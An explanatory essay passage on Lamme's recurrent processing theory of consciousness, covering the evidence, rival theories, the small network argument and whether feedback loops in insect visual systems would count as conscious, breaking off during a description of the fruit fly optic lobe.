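# Recurrent processing theory and invertebrate vision: do feedback loops in insects and cephalopods count as conscious?

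## What recurrent processing theory says about conscious perception

Recurrent processing theory holds that a stimulus produces a conscious visual sensation when neurons at later stages of the visual system send signals back to neurons at earlier stages, so that the two levels interact. According to the theory, the subject need not attend to the stimulus, remember it or be able to report it. Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, based the theory on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and on later experiments with people.

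Most of the argument about the theory concerns humans, but the visual system of a fly also contains feedback loops. Whether this implies that the fly sees consciously depends on what kind of feedback the theory requires and how strong the evidence is that such feedback is enough for experience.

"Consciously" here refers to phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, as there is something it is like to see red. In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished this from access consciousness. According to the summary of his definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018), a representation is access-conscious if the subject can use it freely in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. A person who says "I see a red light" shows that she has access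 to what she sees. Lamme and his critics mainly disagree about whether phenomenal consciousness can occur without access.

Signals from the eye pass through a series of processing stages. Feedforward connections carry signals to later stages, feedback connections carry them back to earlier ones, and lateral connections join neurons within a stage. A signal's first passage through the series is called the feedforward sweep. In primates, the first cortical stage is the primary visual cortex, or V1, where each neuron responds to simple features, such as the orientation of a line, in one small patch of the scene. Neurons in later stages respond to complex things such as faces.

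### The four stages

In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), proponents of five theories each present their own. Lamme, presenting recurrent processing theory, describes four stages of processing. Until about 100 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, the feedforward sweep extracts features such as motion, orientation and colour. At about 200 milliseconds, the sweep may reach frontal and motor areas, where the brain prepares actions. Around the same time, neurons within the visual cortex begin to exchange signals, which is called local recurrence. Finally, the exchange may spread to the whole brain, and the subject can then hold the stimulus in working memory and report it.

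The stages fit a two-by-two scheme based on how deep into the brain the signal travels, which depends on attention, and whether processing is purely feedforward or also recurrent.

| | Feedforward only | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow (sensory areas)** | Feature extraction; unconscious | Local recurrence; phenomenal consciousness, or "seeing" |
| **Deep (up to frontal areas)** | Preparation of action; unconscious | Global recurrence; access consciousness, or "knowing" |

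Lamme argues that whether processing is conscious depends entirely on whether it is recurrent, not on how deep it goes. He points to experiments in which stimuli that people could not see still activated frontal regions and triggered inhibitory control, the holding back of a response.

Local recurrence also changes how V1 neurons respond. Each neuron codes for one small feature, but recurrent signals make its response depend on what surrounds that feature, an effect neuroscientists call contextual modulation. Lamme takes this to be a sign of perceptual organisation, in which the visual system groups features, separates figure from ground and fills in missing contours, and so comes to represent a scene as whole objects.

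### Evidence from monkeys

The theory began with experiments on how the visual cortex separates a figure from its background. In Lamme (1995), *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, awake macaques viewed screens full of short line segments or moving dots. In a square patch, the lines had a different orientation or the dots moved in a different direction, so the patch stood out as a figure, and the monkeys indicated it with an eye movement. A V1 neuron receives input from only a tiny part of the screen, where a line segment can be the same whether it belongs to the figure or the background. The neuron's first response is therefore the same in both cases, but its later response is stronger when the segment belongs to the figure. The stronger response occurs across the whole figure, not only at its edges.

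In *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998) compared this later signal in awake and anaesthetised monkeys. The feedforward sweep persisted when the monkeys were unconscious. V1 neurons still responded to line segments and kept their basic tuning, but the contextual modulation that distinguishes figure from background disappeared.

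On its own this is a loose correlation, since an anaesthetic changes activity throughout the brain and would suppress global recurrence as well. *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020) reports more direct evidence. When awake monkeys failed to detect a figure, the early V1 responses were present but the figure-ground modulation was again missing. Lamme also found that altering the decision criteria changed how readily the monkeys reported a figure, without a matching change in the recurrent signal. He says this result led him to treat the experience and the report of it as separate.

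In people, researchers can interrupt the exchange of signals with transcranial magnetic stimulation, a magnetic pulse through the skull that briefly disturbs the cortex beneath. *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision*, a review from 2014, describes an experiment that delivered pulses at different delays after a moving stimulus, either over early visual cortex or over V5, a later area that responds to motion. At the shortest delays, only a pulse over early visual cortex abolished the perception of motion. At longer delays, only a pulse over V5 did, and at still longer delays, only a pulse over early visual cortex did again. This order would be expected if the signal has to travel up to V5 and back before the person sees the motion.

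### Masking and the attentional blink

None of this separates local from global recurrence, and the theory depends on that distinction. Fahrenfort, Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2017) tried to separate them in *Perceptual integration without conscious access* by comparing two ways of making people miss a picture. In masking, a second image follows the picture so closely that the viewer cannot see the picture. In the attentional blink, the viewer looks for two targets in a rapid stream of images and tends to miss the second if it comes soon after the first, because attention is still occupied. Masking should interrupt local recurrence, whereas the blink should leave it running and only prevent the signal from spreading further.

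The pictures were Kanizsa figures, in which black discs, each with a wedge cut out, are placed so that the viewer sees a shape whose edges are not drawn. If the same discs are turned the wrong way, the shape disappears. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and trained a classifier, a program that learns to identify from the recording which picture was on the screen. The classifier could detect the contrast of the discs under both masking and the attentional blink, as expected for a feature that the feedforward sweep extracts. It could detect the illusory shape during the attentional blink but not under masking, although both manipulations impaired people's judgements about the shape.

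The comparison was flawed because masking had reduced performance to about chance and the blink had not, so masking may simply have been the stronger treatment. In a control experiment with weaker masks, the brain's response to the illusory shape partly survived masking too. Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, repeated the test with 30 participants and adjusted the contrast of the mask until people were as accurate with masked targets as with blinked ones, which followed the first target by 200 or 300 milliseconds instead of 900. Participants' confidence ratings also tracked their accuracy equally well in the two conditions.

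With performance equal, three signals behaved differently:

- The signal for local contrast, at 75 to 95 milliseconds, did not differ between masking and the blink.
- A first signal for the illusory triangle, at 200 to 250 milliseconds over the back of the head, suffered more from masking than from the blink.
- A second signal for the triangle, at 375 to 475 milliseconds, suffered equally from both.

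Noorman and colleagues interpret the first triangle signal as a marker of local recurrence and the second as a marker of global recurrence. They infer this from the signals' timing and scalp location, since EEG does not record feedback directly. Still, the result removes the most obvious objection to the 2017 study and supports the division into stages.

The experiment supports Lamme's view of consciousness less clearly. The attentional blink also weakened the first triangle signal, so local recurrence is at best partly independent of attention. Participants' reports closely followed the later signal. If report is the measure of consciousness, the experience came late, but the experiment is also compatible with participants having had an organised percept in visual cortex that they failed to access.

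### Why Lamme places experience at local recurrence

Lamme concedes that such a dispute can become "almost a matter of taste", because each side starts from its own criterion of consciousness. He proposes asking instead what conscious vision is like and which process could explain it. We see a face as one thing, with its shape, colour and position together, although some 30 to 40 visual areas process different kinds of information. We also see more than the stimulus contains, as with the Kanizsa triangle. Knowledge does not correct what we see, so an illusion persists after somebody has explained it.

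He argues that local recurrence accounts for all of this because it binds features into objects. Once the features are bound, processing spreads to frontal areas. This adds attention, memory and report, none of which changes how the scene looks in any basic way. He adds that if this spread made vision conscious, one would expect knowledge to mix into perception and dispel illusions.

Lamme also argues that vision is richer than report. People who see an array of objects twice often fail to notice that one object has changed. If a cue shown between the two arrays points to the object, they recognise it well. Lamme concludes that people see the whole first array in detail but miss the change because the second array overwrites their memory of the first before they can use it.

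The best-known rival is global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues introduced in 1998. It holds that a content becomes conscious when it triggers a sudden, self-sustaining wave of activity ("ignition") that makes it available across the brain, including the prefrontal cortex. A signal confined to sensory areas is preconscious, meaning that it could become conscious if attention turned to it. Dehaene also uses the theory to explain the unity of perception, since a single content of the workspace can combine many features, such as a speaker's face, voice and words. He cites recordings from monkeys that looked for a very faint dot. Visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot, while prefrontal neurons ignited only when they reported one, even on trials with no dot. Dehaene infers that visual areas cannot be the basis of conscious perception.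 This assumes that the monkeys did not see the dots they failed to report, which Lamme rejects. The recordings are still a problem for any version of Lamme's theory on which strong activity in visual cortex would be enough for conscious perception.

Higher-order theories set a different condition for experience. According to Stephen Fleming, who presented them in the same debate, a representation of a red apple can guide the hand to the apple without any experience. On this view, experience requires the brain to also monitor or represent that first representation, for instance by tracking how reliable it is, so local recurrence without such monitoring is unconscious. Lamme replies that the brain integrates the apple's features before any monitoring starts, so higher-order theories do not explain the unity of experience. That may be true, but it does not show that an integrated representation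 is experienced.

### Is recurrence necessary, and is it sufficient?

Tsuchiya and van Boxtel (2010), in *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?*, accept much of Lamme's framework but doubt that recurrent processing is either necessary or sufficient for consciousness. They suggest that a person may consciously perceive the gist of a scene through feedforward processing alone, in which case recurrence would not be necessary. They question sufficiency by citing studies of perceptual suppression, in which an object in front of the eyes vanishes from awareness. Recordings show recurrent processing in visual cortex for the object even though the subject cannot see it.

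Lamme classes scene gist as something the feedforward sweep extracts unconsciously. This classification keeps the theory consistent but does not settle whether people experience the gist at that moment. The objection about suppressed objects is more serious, but a defender could use Lamme's 2020 review to answer it. The review sorts visual functions by whether they survive when a stimulus is invisible. Some interactions between neighbouring parts of an image, such as those that alter apparent brightness, persist to a degree under anaesthesia or masking, but figure-ground separation does not. A defender can therefore grant that some recurrent activity is unconscious and hold that only the activity that organises the scene is conscious. On this view, a loop alone is no longer sufficient for consciousness, and Lamme does not say how much organisation is enough or how small a circuit could supply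 it.

Allen, Viola and colleagues (2020) directly tested the link between recurrent processing and conscious perception in *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*. Fifty people each completed 1,920 trials, and a faint arrow appeared in half of them. They said whether they had seen the arrow, whether they had seen anything, and whether the arrow pointed left or right. In the stimulation blocks, every trial included a magnetic pulse over visual cortex at 110 milliseconds. Most also included a second pulse, either early (30 or 70 milliseconds) to disturb the feedforward sweep or late (150 or 190 milliseconds) to disturb recurrence.

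If the sweep is unconscious and recurrence is conscious, early pulses should mainly impair guesses about arrows that people say they did not see, and late pulses should mainly impair conscious detection. The first prediction held, most clearly in the comparison between the earliest and latest pulses. The second failed, because early pulses lowered conscious detection by 0.06 more than late pulses did, on a scale where performance without real stimulation was about 0.5. An exploratory analysis found that late pulses instead made people more willing to say they had seen something, whatever was on the screen. Allen and colleagues suggest that the early phase is involved in perception and the late phase in the decision to report.

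A defender will answer that recurrence needs input, so a pulse that disrupts the feedforward sweep also disrupts all later processing. Early pulses should then impair detection even if the sweep only enables experience. Allen and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that the line between enabling consciousness and constituting it is hard to maintain. The defender's argument seems stronger, particularly because the pulse at 110 milliseconds had already disturbed recurrence in every stimulation condition, as the researchers acknowledge. The study is therefore weak evidence against the theory, though it plainly did not find the clean separation that the theory predicts.

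Some of the supporting evidence has a related weakness. Tapia and Beck (2014), in *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, review proposals that masks and magnetic pulses can disturb feedforward as well as feedback signals, depending on their timing. A masking experiment therefore depends on the assumption that the mask spared the feedforward sweep, so it matters that Noorman and colleagues could still decode local contrast.

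The most recent challenge to the sufficiency of recurrent processing comes from experiments in which participants see stimuli without having to report them. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) review these experiments in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*. Without a report, much of the frontal activity disappears, as Lamme would expect. But most of the studies still find that activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, such as the inferior frontal cortex, tracks what people consciously see. Mudrik and colleagues propose that perceptual organisation and access are both necessary for consciousness, so an organised percept that cannot influence the rest of the system is unconscious. If this is right, Lamme has identified one of two necessary conditions, and feedback in an animal's visual system would leave open whether the animal sees consciously.

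### The verdict on animals

Lamme's own position on animals is more generous. In the paper from the 2022 debate, the proponents summarise their theories' commitments in a table. For recurrent processing theory, the basic mechanisms of conscious phenomenology "could be shared with other animals (up to insects)", while the content of an animal's experience depends on its senses and nervous system. The workspace proponents give crows as their example of a non-human species with the relevant mechanisms, and the higher-order proponents are agnostic about animals.

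According to the same table, the theory is functionalist, meaning that what matters is the function a process performs, and recurrent interactions happen to perform that function in most brains. This is why the theory can apply to insects, which have no cerebral cortex. The experiments behind it were done on the cortex of macaques and people, and the paper describes all five theories in the debate as primarily "corticocentric". To conclude from the theory that a fly sees consciously, one has to show that feedback in the fly's visual system performs the same kind of function.

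## What counts as local recurrence, and how small a loop would satisfy it

Lamme's claim that local recurrence is enough for a conscious sensation leaves open how large the loop must be and what it must do. Two neurons that excite each other form a loop, as do the areas of a monkey's visual cortex when they separate a figure from its background. Hardly anyone thinks the two neurons see anything, so whether insects should count as conscious depends on where the theory's threshold lies between these cases and whether that threshold is justified.

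### A model with two stages

A simple model makes the possible requirements easier to compare. Suppose a visual system has two stages, each with some number of neurons, and that time advances in steps:

```
r1(t+1) = f( W1·s(t) + L·r1(t) + B·r2(t) )
r2(t+1) = f( W2·r1(t) )
```

Here s(t) is the stimulus at step t, a list of numbers with one for each point of the image. The lists r1(t) and r2(t) give the activity of the neurons in the first and second stages. The capital letters are tables of connection strengths, or weights, where a positive weight excites and a negative one inhibits. W1 carries the stimulus into the first stage, and W2 carries first-stage activity to the second. L contains the lateral connections within the first stage, and B contains the feedback from the second stage to the first. The function f turns a neuron's summed input into its response, for example by replacing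 a negative sum with zero.

If every entry in L and B is zero, the system is feedforward. The first stage reflects the stimulus one step earlier, the second stage reflects the stimulus two steps earlier, and no trace of older stimuli remains. Lamme counts both kinds of added connection as recurrent. The figure summarising his theory in the debate paper by Mudrik and colleagues shows recurrent interactions running through horizontal connections within areas or through feedback from higher areas to lower ones.

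A non-zero entry in L or B does not guarantee a closed loop. If neuron *a* excites its neighbour *b*, and *b* sends nothing back by any route, activity never returns to *a*. Likewise, a feedback connection from a second-stage neuron to a first-stage neuron closes a loop only if the first-stage neuron helps drive the second-stage one. An anatomist therefore has to trace whole circuits in a wiring diagram, not just count the backward connections.

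The model reproduces the order of events in Lamme's monkey recordings. If a stimulus appears at step 0 and stays on, first-stage neurons respond at step 1. Each receives input only from its own patch of the image, so this first response is the same for figure and background. The surroundings can affect the response only after that. Lateral signals from neighbours can change it from step 2, and feedback can change it from step 3, since the signal has to reach the second stage and come back.

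A late effect does not prove feedback, however. Lamme points out that a slower second feedforward stream or a slow arousal signal from below the cortex could mimic it. For his own recordings, he relies on lesion experiments in monkeys, which confirmed that the late signal came from feedback. Recordings from another species would need a similar check.

The smallest loop has one neuron in each stage and no lateral connections. Suppose the neurons are linear, so that f leaves the sum unchanged, and that W1 is 1 and both W2 and B are 0.5. A single pulse of stimulus gives the first neuron an activity of 1. One step later the second neuron has an activity of 0.5, then the first has 0.25, and the activity keeps halving at each step. After seven steps less than 1 per cent of the pulse is left. If W2 and B were both 1, the pulse would circulate forever, and with larger weights it would grow.

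If the stimulus stays on, the first neuron settles at about 1.33 instead of 1, because the returning signal adds to the input. The pair keeps a fading trace of a past stimulus and amplifies a present one. A feedforward circuit of the same size can do neither, although a longer feedforward chain could reproduce this behaviour for any finite period.

### Four readings of the requirement

"Local recurrence is enough" could express at least four different claims. The names in the table are for convenience and do not come from Lamme.

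| Reading | What is enough for a conscious sensation | Could two neurons satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Any closed loop between neurons | Yes |
| **Sensory-feedback** | A sensory pathway's own feedback or lateral signals alter its response to the current stimulus | Yes, if they belong to a sensory pathway |
| **Perceptual-organisation** | The recurrent activity also carries out perceptual organisation, so that the system represents unified objects | No |
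| **Cortical** | The loop runs in cerebral cortex or through cell types found there | Yes, if they are in the cortex, unless the reading also requires a function |

The minimal reading takes Lamme's shortest formulations literally. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* states the hypothesis that a system is phenomenally conscious if it feeds information back from later stages of processing to earlier ones, and unconscious if it does not. One of Lamme's arguments points in the same direction. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Recurrent processing theory and the function of consciousness* (2020), a blog post about his papers, he argues that if we accept that the brain's right hemisphere has experiences even though it lacks language, we should be open to experience in other parts of the brain, particularly wherever recurrent processing occurs. But this openness is much weaker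 than the claim that every loop is conscious.

The sensory-feedback reading is closer to the experiments. In one that Lamme cites in the debate paper, faces that people could not see still activated the fusiform face area, a late visual region that responds to faces. People saw the face only when this region interacted with earlier visual areas. The loop matters here because it returns a signal about the current stimulus to neurons that are already processing it.

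*Conscious birds*, a review that applies several theories to birds, turns this idea into two requirements. The animal must have feedforward and feedback connections along its sensory pathways, and the neurons must exchange signals in both directions during perception. The anatomical requirement also includes links to parietal and frontal structures, which makes it stricter than Lamme's own condition for "seeing".

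The best evidence for the perceptual-organisation reading is Lamme's summary of his commitments in the debate paper's table. He lists the theory's key computational feature as perceptual organisation, integration and inference, achieved through interactions between units that represent individual features. Mudrik and Melloni, who moderated the debate, similarly write that, by his criterion, perceptual organisation is enough to identify a conscious state.

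The perceptual-organisation reading also fits Lamme's functionalism. But if only the function matters, a system that organised a scene without recurrence should qualify too, and Lamme says that conscious experience from purely feedforward processing would be a big challenge to his theory. The reading therefore has to require both the loop and the function.

The cortical reading draws on research in mammals. *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, an experimental study from 2025, defines recurrent mechanisms as feedback between higher and lower cortical areas together with lateral connections within sensory areas. This definition is natural for work on mammals, but it isn't an argument that cortex is necessary. Lamme originally held that consciousness requires feedback to return all the way to V1, but he told the other participants in the debate that he no longer considers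 this necessary. His remark that the basic mechanisms could extend to insects also conflicts with a cortical requirement.

### The small network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argued in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that, for any theory that identifies consciousness with a type of neural processing, one can construct a very small network that has the required property but that nobody would want to call conscious. For Lamme's theory, two neurons that connect to each other are enough. They form a recurrent system, so if recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, the pair is conscious.

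A more elaborate example uses seven neurons. It is aimed at theories that identify conscious states with resonance, in which signals between two levels reinforce each other until the activity becomes stable. Three input neurons connect to three competing neurons, and the winner's activity resonates with the input. The seventh neuron controls "vigilance", or how closely an input must match a stored pattern for the network to accept it. This network can develop resonant states that support learning and working memory.

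An obvious response is that real conscious systems have something else as well. Herzog and colleagues consider four additions.

A small network can have attention if it receives one extra input from a second group of neurons, and that group may contain very few cells.

A basic calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people, presumably without consciousness. Experiments also indicate that some attention and cognition occur unconsciously in humans.

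There is no evident reason why a row of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its left and right neighbours, should be more capable of consciousness than a row of three connected the same way.

Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi proposed a measure of complexity that is high for a group of neurons that interacts only loosely with the rest of the network and has many possible internal states. Herzog and colleagues describe a network that scores high on it with only nine neurons, in three weakly linked clusters of three. Each neuron's state consists of *p* binary digits, which gives 2^*p* possible states. The neurons in a cluster settle the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, and each later digit in half the time of the one before. The total is always under 200 milliseconds, however many digits there are, so a cluster can converge on one of arbitrarily many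 states within that time.

The last example is a mathematical construction, and no real neuron could distinguish unlimited states in ever shorter times. It exposes a weakness in one measure of complexity but doesn't show that three biological neurons could do the same. The argument about number shows that a long row of identical connections adds nothing interesting, but it leaves open whether a large number of neurons matters when they are organised in the right way.

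Herzog and colleagues see recurrence as one of a set of conditions that together would be sufficient for consciousness, and current theories have not identified the rest. Neurons lose their inputs quickly, while conscious perception seems to take several hundred milliseconds, so something has to hold and process the stimulus in the meantime, and recurrent connections can do that.

Their argument depends on the judgement that tiny networks are unconscious. They give no experimental evidence for this judgement, and a theorist could reject it. The same strategy works against synchronised firing and against theories that require a system to represent its own states, so it gives no reason to prefer a rival to Lamme's theory. It does establish that anyone who judges two neurons to be unconscious cannot consistently accept the minimal reading. The sensory-feedback reading has the same problem. In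 the two-neuron model above, the returning signal raised the response to a current stimulus from 1 to about 1.33, so the pair meets that reading's requirement if the first neuron is a sensory neuron.

### Accepting a trace of consciousness

One reply is to accept the conclusion and say that every small recurrent network is conscious to some almost vanishing degree. Herzog and colleagues attribute this view to Lamme's *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), though that article mainly proposes that researchers give neural measures the same standing as behaviour and introspection when they define consciousness. In his later writings, Lamme treats the consciousness of tiny networks as a problem to solve.

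The reply is consistent because it needs no arbitrary number of neurons at which experience begins, and a very faint experience in two neurons may seem less absurd than a full one. But it would attribute consciousness to almost every nervous system and to many separate circuits within each. This is not strictly panpsychism, the view that everything has some experience, because it excludes things without neurons, such as stones.

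Herzog and colleagues ask what would happen if someone connected two conscious networks of three neurons each. The two consciousnesses might merge or remain separate, and new groups of neurons spanning both networks might also have experiences of their own. Recurrence alone does not determine which of these would happen. If the connecting weights are zero, there are two recurrent systems, but any weights above zero in both directions, however small, also create a larger system of six neurons. A theorist then has to say either that a tiny change in a weight abruptly unites two subjects, or that subjects can merge by degrees, which is hard to make sense of.

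This is especially awkward for Lamme because the unity of experience is one of his main reasons for favouring local recurrence. If every loop had its own experience, the visual cortex would contain an enormous number of experiences, and the theory would need a further principle to explain why a person has a single view of a face. Dehaene raised a related objection at the debate, arguing that if each sensory cortex has its own feedback loops, Lamme's theory allows several conscious experiences to run in parallel, one for each sense. Lamme could more easily accept separate experiences for vision and hearing than for every pair of neurons within vision.

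### The missing ingredient

Lamme (2018) says in *Challenges for theories of consciousness* that many theories seem to imply a high degree of panpsychism, so either we accept that implication or the theories need a further ingredient that sets a lower bound on which beings or devices have experiences. He calls this the problem of the missing ingredient.

By the time of the debate paper, he had conceded that his theory needs such an addition. Asked what would refute it, he first proposed finding recurrent interactions in a person who is not conscious of the information, once researchers had ruled out failures of attention, memory or report. But he immediately called this an "almost trivial challenge", because some neurons surely continue to interact recurrently even in deeply unconscious states. Recurrent interactions also occur in the spinal cord, which most researchers do not think contributes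 to conscious experience. He concluded that the theory must better specify the "precise nature and extent" of the recurrence that produces experience.

The concession means that the minimal reading cannot be his current view. It also creates a problem for the sensory-feedback reading, since the spinal cord receives touch and pain signals, and local circuits there adjust them before they reach the brain. A defender could define a sensory pathway as beginning in the brain, but would then have to explain why the location matters, because otherwise the boundary would only reflect our existing beliefs about which structures are unconscious.

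"Extent" suggests that the loop must be large enough. Mudrik and Melloni asked how many neurons and areas must take part. Would feedback from the second visual area to V1 suffice, or must the loop include the whole visual system up to the inferior temporal cortex, whose neurons respond to complex objects? *Consciousness as Inference in Time*, Melloni's earlier commentary on Lamme, also focused on the spatial scale of integration. The required size would affect timing too, because neighbouring areas complete their exchange sooner than distant ones. If each exchange is sufficient, one glance at a face would produce a succession of partial experiences.

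Dropping the requirement that feedback reach V1 makes the theory easier to apply to other animals, but it also removes one of the few definite answers to these questions. Requiring a minimum number of areas would add a definite answer, but it would be difficult to apply to insects because researchers divide the primate cortex into areas by criteria that have no exact counterpart in a fly. A minimum number of neurons would be easier to apply across species, but the row of ten billion neurons is a reason to doubt that the number alone could be what is missing.

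In the debate paper's table, Lamme lists two other candidates, both marked as only possible: perceptual learning, alongside perceptual organisation, and the activation of NMDA receptors, which some neurons use to receive signals, alongside recurrence. Learning is attractive because feedback activates neurons at different levels together, which lets the brain strengthen the connections between them. But requiring learning alone would exclude few small circuits, since even the seven-neuron network can learn. Requiring NMDA receptors could exclude some circuits, but it would make the requirement depend on cell types, and someone would have to explain what those cells contribute to experience.

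Closer To Truth's *Lamme's Recurrent Processing Theory* mentions another objection, that recurrent loops may produce experience only when the rest of the brain is in a suitable state. This could explain why loops that persist under anaesthesia are not conscious, and perhaps why those in the spinal cord never are. But local recurrence would then no longer be sufficient for experience. To apply the condition to an insect, one would need to know which features of a waking human brain it requires. A fly might have an equivalent of wakefulness, but it would not have one of an active thalamus and cortex.

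### Organisation as a lower bound

Perceptual organisation is a better candidate because the theory already uses it to explain what conscious vision is like, so it isn't just a way to exclude the spinal cord. It also separates cases roughly as Lamme needs. In his anaesthetised monkeys, V1 neurons lost the signal that distinguished figure from background, so other recurrent activity could remain without contradicting the theory. Spinal circuits control reflexes and adjust incoming signals, but we have no good reason to think they group features into the objects of a scene.

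Lateral connections can produce contextual modulation without representing features as one object or assigning them to a figure. Suppose three first-stage neurons sit in a row and each inhibits its immediate neighbours with a weight of −0.2. When only the middle neuron's patch contains a line, its response is 1. When all three patches contain lines, its response starts at 1, falls to 0.6 at the next step, and later settles at about 0.65. This is contextual modulation because the middle neuron's response changes while the stimulus in its own patch stays the same, but the circuit has only reduced its response to a repeated feature.

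A slightly different circuit comes closer. Three first-stage neurons each respond to line segments in one of three adjacent patches, and only the outer two patches contain a line. A second-stage neuron becomes active only if both outer neurons are active, and it then excites the middle neuron, which becomes active even though its patch is empty. These four neurons have filled in a missing contour, which is one of the operations that make up perceptual organisation.

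So the small network argument applies again in a new form. A defender can reasonably answer that filling in one gap is not the same as representing a scene as unified objects, which requires a visual system to determine which edges belong together, which side of an edge is the figure and how parts fit into a whole, across many different images. But these abilities come in degrees, and Lamme doesn't specify what level is sufficient, so the perceptual-organisation reading gives researchers something to look for but no sharp threshold.

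In *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) compare 13 theories against a checklist. They require a theory to specify whether it concerns the content of consciousness, such as whether a person sees a particular arrow, or the state of being conscious, as opposed to being asleep or anaesthetised. Its proposed mechanism should be both necessary and sufficient to explain the data. The theory should also account for what they call paradigm cases, in which the same sort of processing has a conscious and an unconscious version.

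In masking, an arrow that a viewer fails to see can still speed up the response to the masking image if both point the same way, and researchers can make the arrow visible or invisible by varying the interval between the two. Lamme's theory explains this fairly well because it offers a mechanism, the loss of recurrent signals, that changes along with perception. It does worse at showing that recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, given what he concedes about the spinal cord and deep unconsciousness.

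The scope of recurrent processing theory is also narrower in practice than in principle. For the debate paper, Mudrik and Melloni consulted a database of experiments on theories of consciousness, in which 97 per cent of the studies bearing on this theory are classified as studies of content. Such studies compare what a conscious person does and does not see. They provide little evidence about which kinds of system can be conscious, and we need such evidence to judge whether insects are conscious.

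Doerig and colleagues also discuss a six-neuron model of binocular rivalry, the alternation in what people see when each eye receives a different image. The model explains the alternation, but they deny that it is a model of consciousness, because a theory of consciousness has to account for much more than rivalry. This requirement on theories does not imply that an animal must be capable of many kinds of experience to have one, so it does not give defenders of the perceptual-organisation reading grounds to dismiss the four-neuron circuit.

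### Why human experiments cannot set the threshold

The threshold would be hard to find by weakening recurrence in human volunteers in small steps, because researchers would have to recognise the point at which the experience disappears. Lamme separates experience from report, so the absence of a report does not show that the experience has gone.

*Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, a 2008 review, objects that it is unclear how to test his claim that recurrence is sufficient for phenomenal consciousness. If neither self-report nor the ability to discriminate stimuli can establish that phenomenal consciousness is absent, the only evidence left is recurrent processing itself. A researcher could measure perceptual organisation instead, but this would assume that organisation marks the boundary of consciousness, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out.

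Even if that report were a reliable guide, human experiments would still compare a human brain with more recurrence to one with less. In both conditions the loops run through cortex, involve millions of neurons and belong to an animal with memory, emotions and a body. The experiments can show that recurrence makes a difference when all of these features are present, but not which of them are necessary.

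The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls this the specificity problem. When we apply a theory of consciousness to other animals, we have to decide how specifically to describe the process that makes a state conscious. We could describe what happened in Lamme's monkeys as feedback between particular areas of primate visual cortex, as feedback that organises a visual scene, or simply as signals returning to an earlier stage. All three descriptions are true of humans and macaques, so the data from these species support them equally. But the most detailed description excludes flies, while the vaguest includes both flies and the spinal cord.

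Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal sentience, objects more generally to using a theory built on human evidence to decide which invertebrates are conscious. A mechanism that is sufficient for consciousness in an otherwise intact human brain may not be sufficient in a nervous system organised very differently. A fly that lacks the mechanism might still be conscious through a different one. The objection is strongest for animals as distant from us as insects and octopuses, because they share far less than monkeys do of the background that the human experiments leave untested.

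Lamme's functionalism offers one principled way to choose among the descriptions. If conscious vision consists in integrating features into organised percepts, the description should be only as specific as that function requires, and details such as the number of cortical layers do not matter. But this approach rests on a philosophical premise that no experiment on humans has established. Someone who thinks that experience depends on particular living tissue, or on access by the rest of the brain, will choose differently.

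A defender of the theory can also argue that shared features raise the probability that an animal is conscious without proving it. Feedback that organises a scene would raise it more than a loop of unknown function. How much more depends on how likely one already thought the theory was. Birch prefers to rely less on any one theory and to look for clusters of abilities that conscious perception seems to make easier in humans. These abilities could support a judgement about an insect independently of its wiring, but only if their link to experience holds outside our species.

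Rival theories face the same problem. Mudrik and Melloni ask much the same questions about the global workspace theory as they asked Lamme: how many neurons must ignite, across how many areas, and which types of cell matter? Anyone applying that theory to an insect would have to decide how widely a signal must spread in a brain far smaller than a human one. Shevlin's problem is therefore no reason to prefer the workspace theory to recurrent processing theory when judging whether insects are conscious.

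Animal experiments can still narrow the issue. Lamme suggests selectively blocking feedback connections with drugs or optogenetics (using light to control genetically modified neurons) to find out whether conscious experience can occur without recurrence. In an animal that cannot describe its experience, the same approach could at least show what the feedback does. If blocking an insect's feedback left it able to respond to edges and motion but unable to separate an object from its background, the insect would meet the perceptual-organisation reading much better than one whose feedback only adjusted the strength of its responses.

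## Feedback connections in the insect optic lobe

The minimal reading requires only a closed loop, while the sensory-feedback reading requires feedback or lateral signals that alter a sensory response. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is the easiest insect to test against both readings because researchers have mapped almost all the neurons and synapses of its visual system. Neuroscientists call such a map a connectome.

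Two teams have catalogued the cells of a whole fly optic lobe, the large visual region behind each eye. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah, Yu and colleagues, 2024) covers a female, and *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (Nern, Loesche and colleagues, 2025) covers a male.

### From the eye to the central brain

A fruit fly's compound eye has about 800 units, each with its own lens and photoreceptors. Signals from the eye pass through four main stages in the optic lobe: the lamina, the medulla, the lobula and the lobula plate.

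Photoreceptors R1 to R6 from each unit end in the lamina, where they contact three cells, L1, L2 and L3, that carry the signal on to the medulla. They also contact amacrine cells, which have no axon and spread across neighbouring parts of the lamina. The other photoreceptors, R7 and R8, run straight through the lamina to the medulla. They respond to a narrower range of wavelengths and are important for colour vision.

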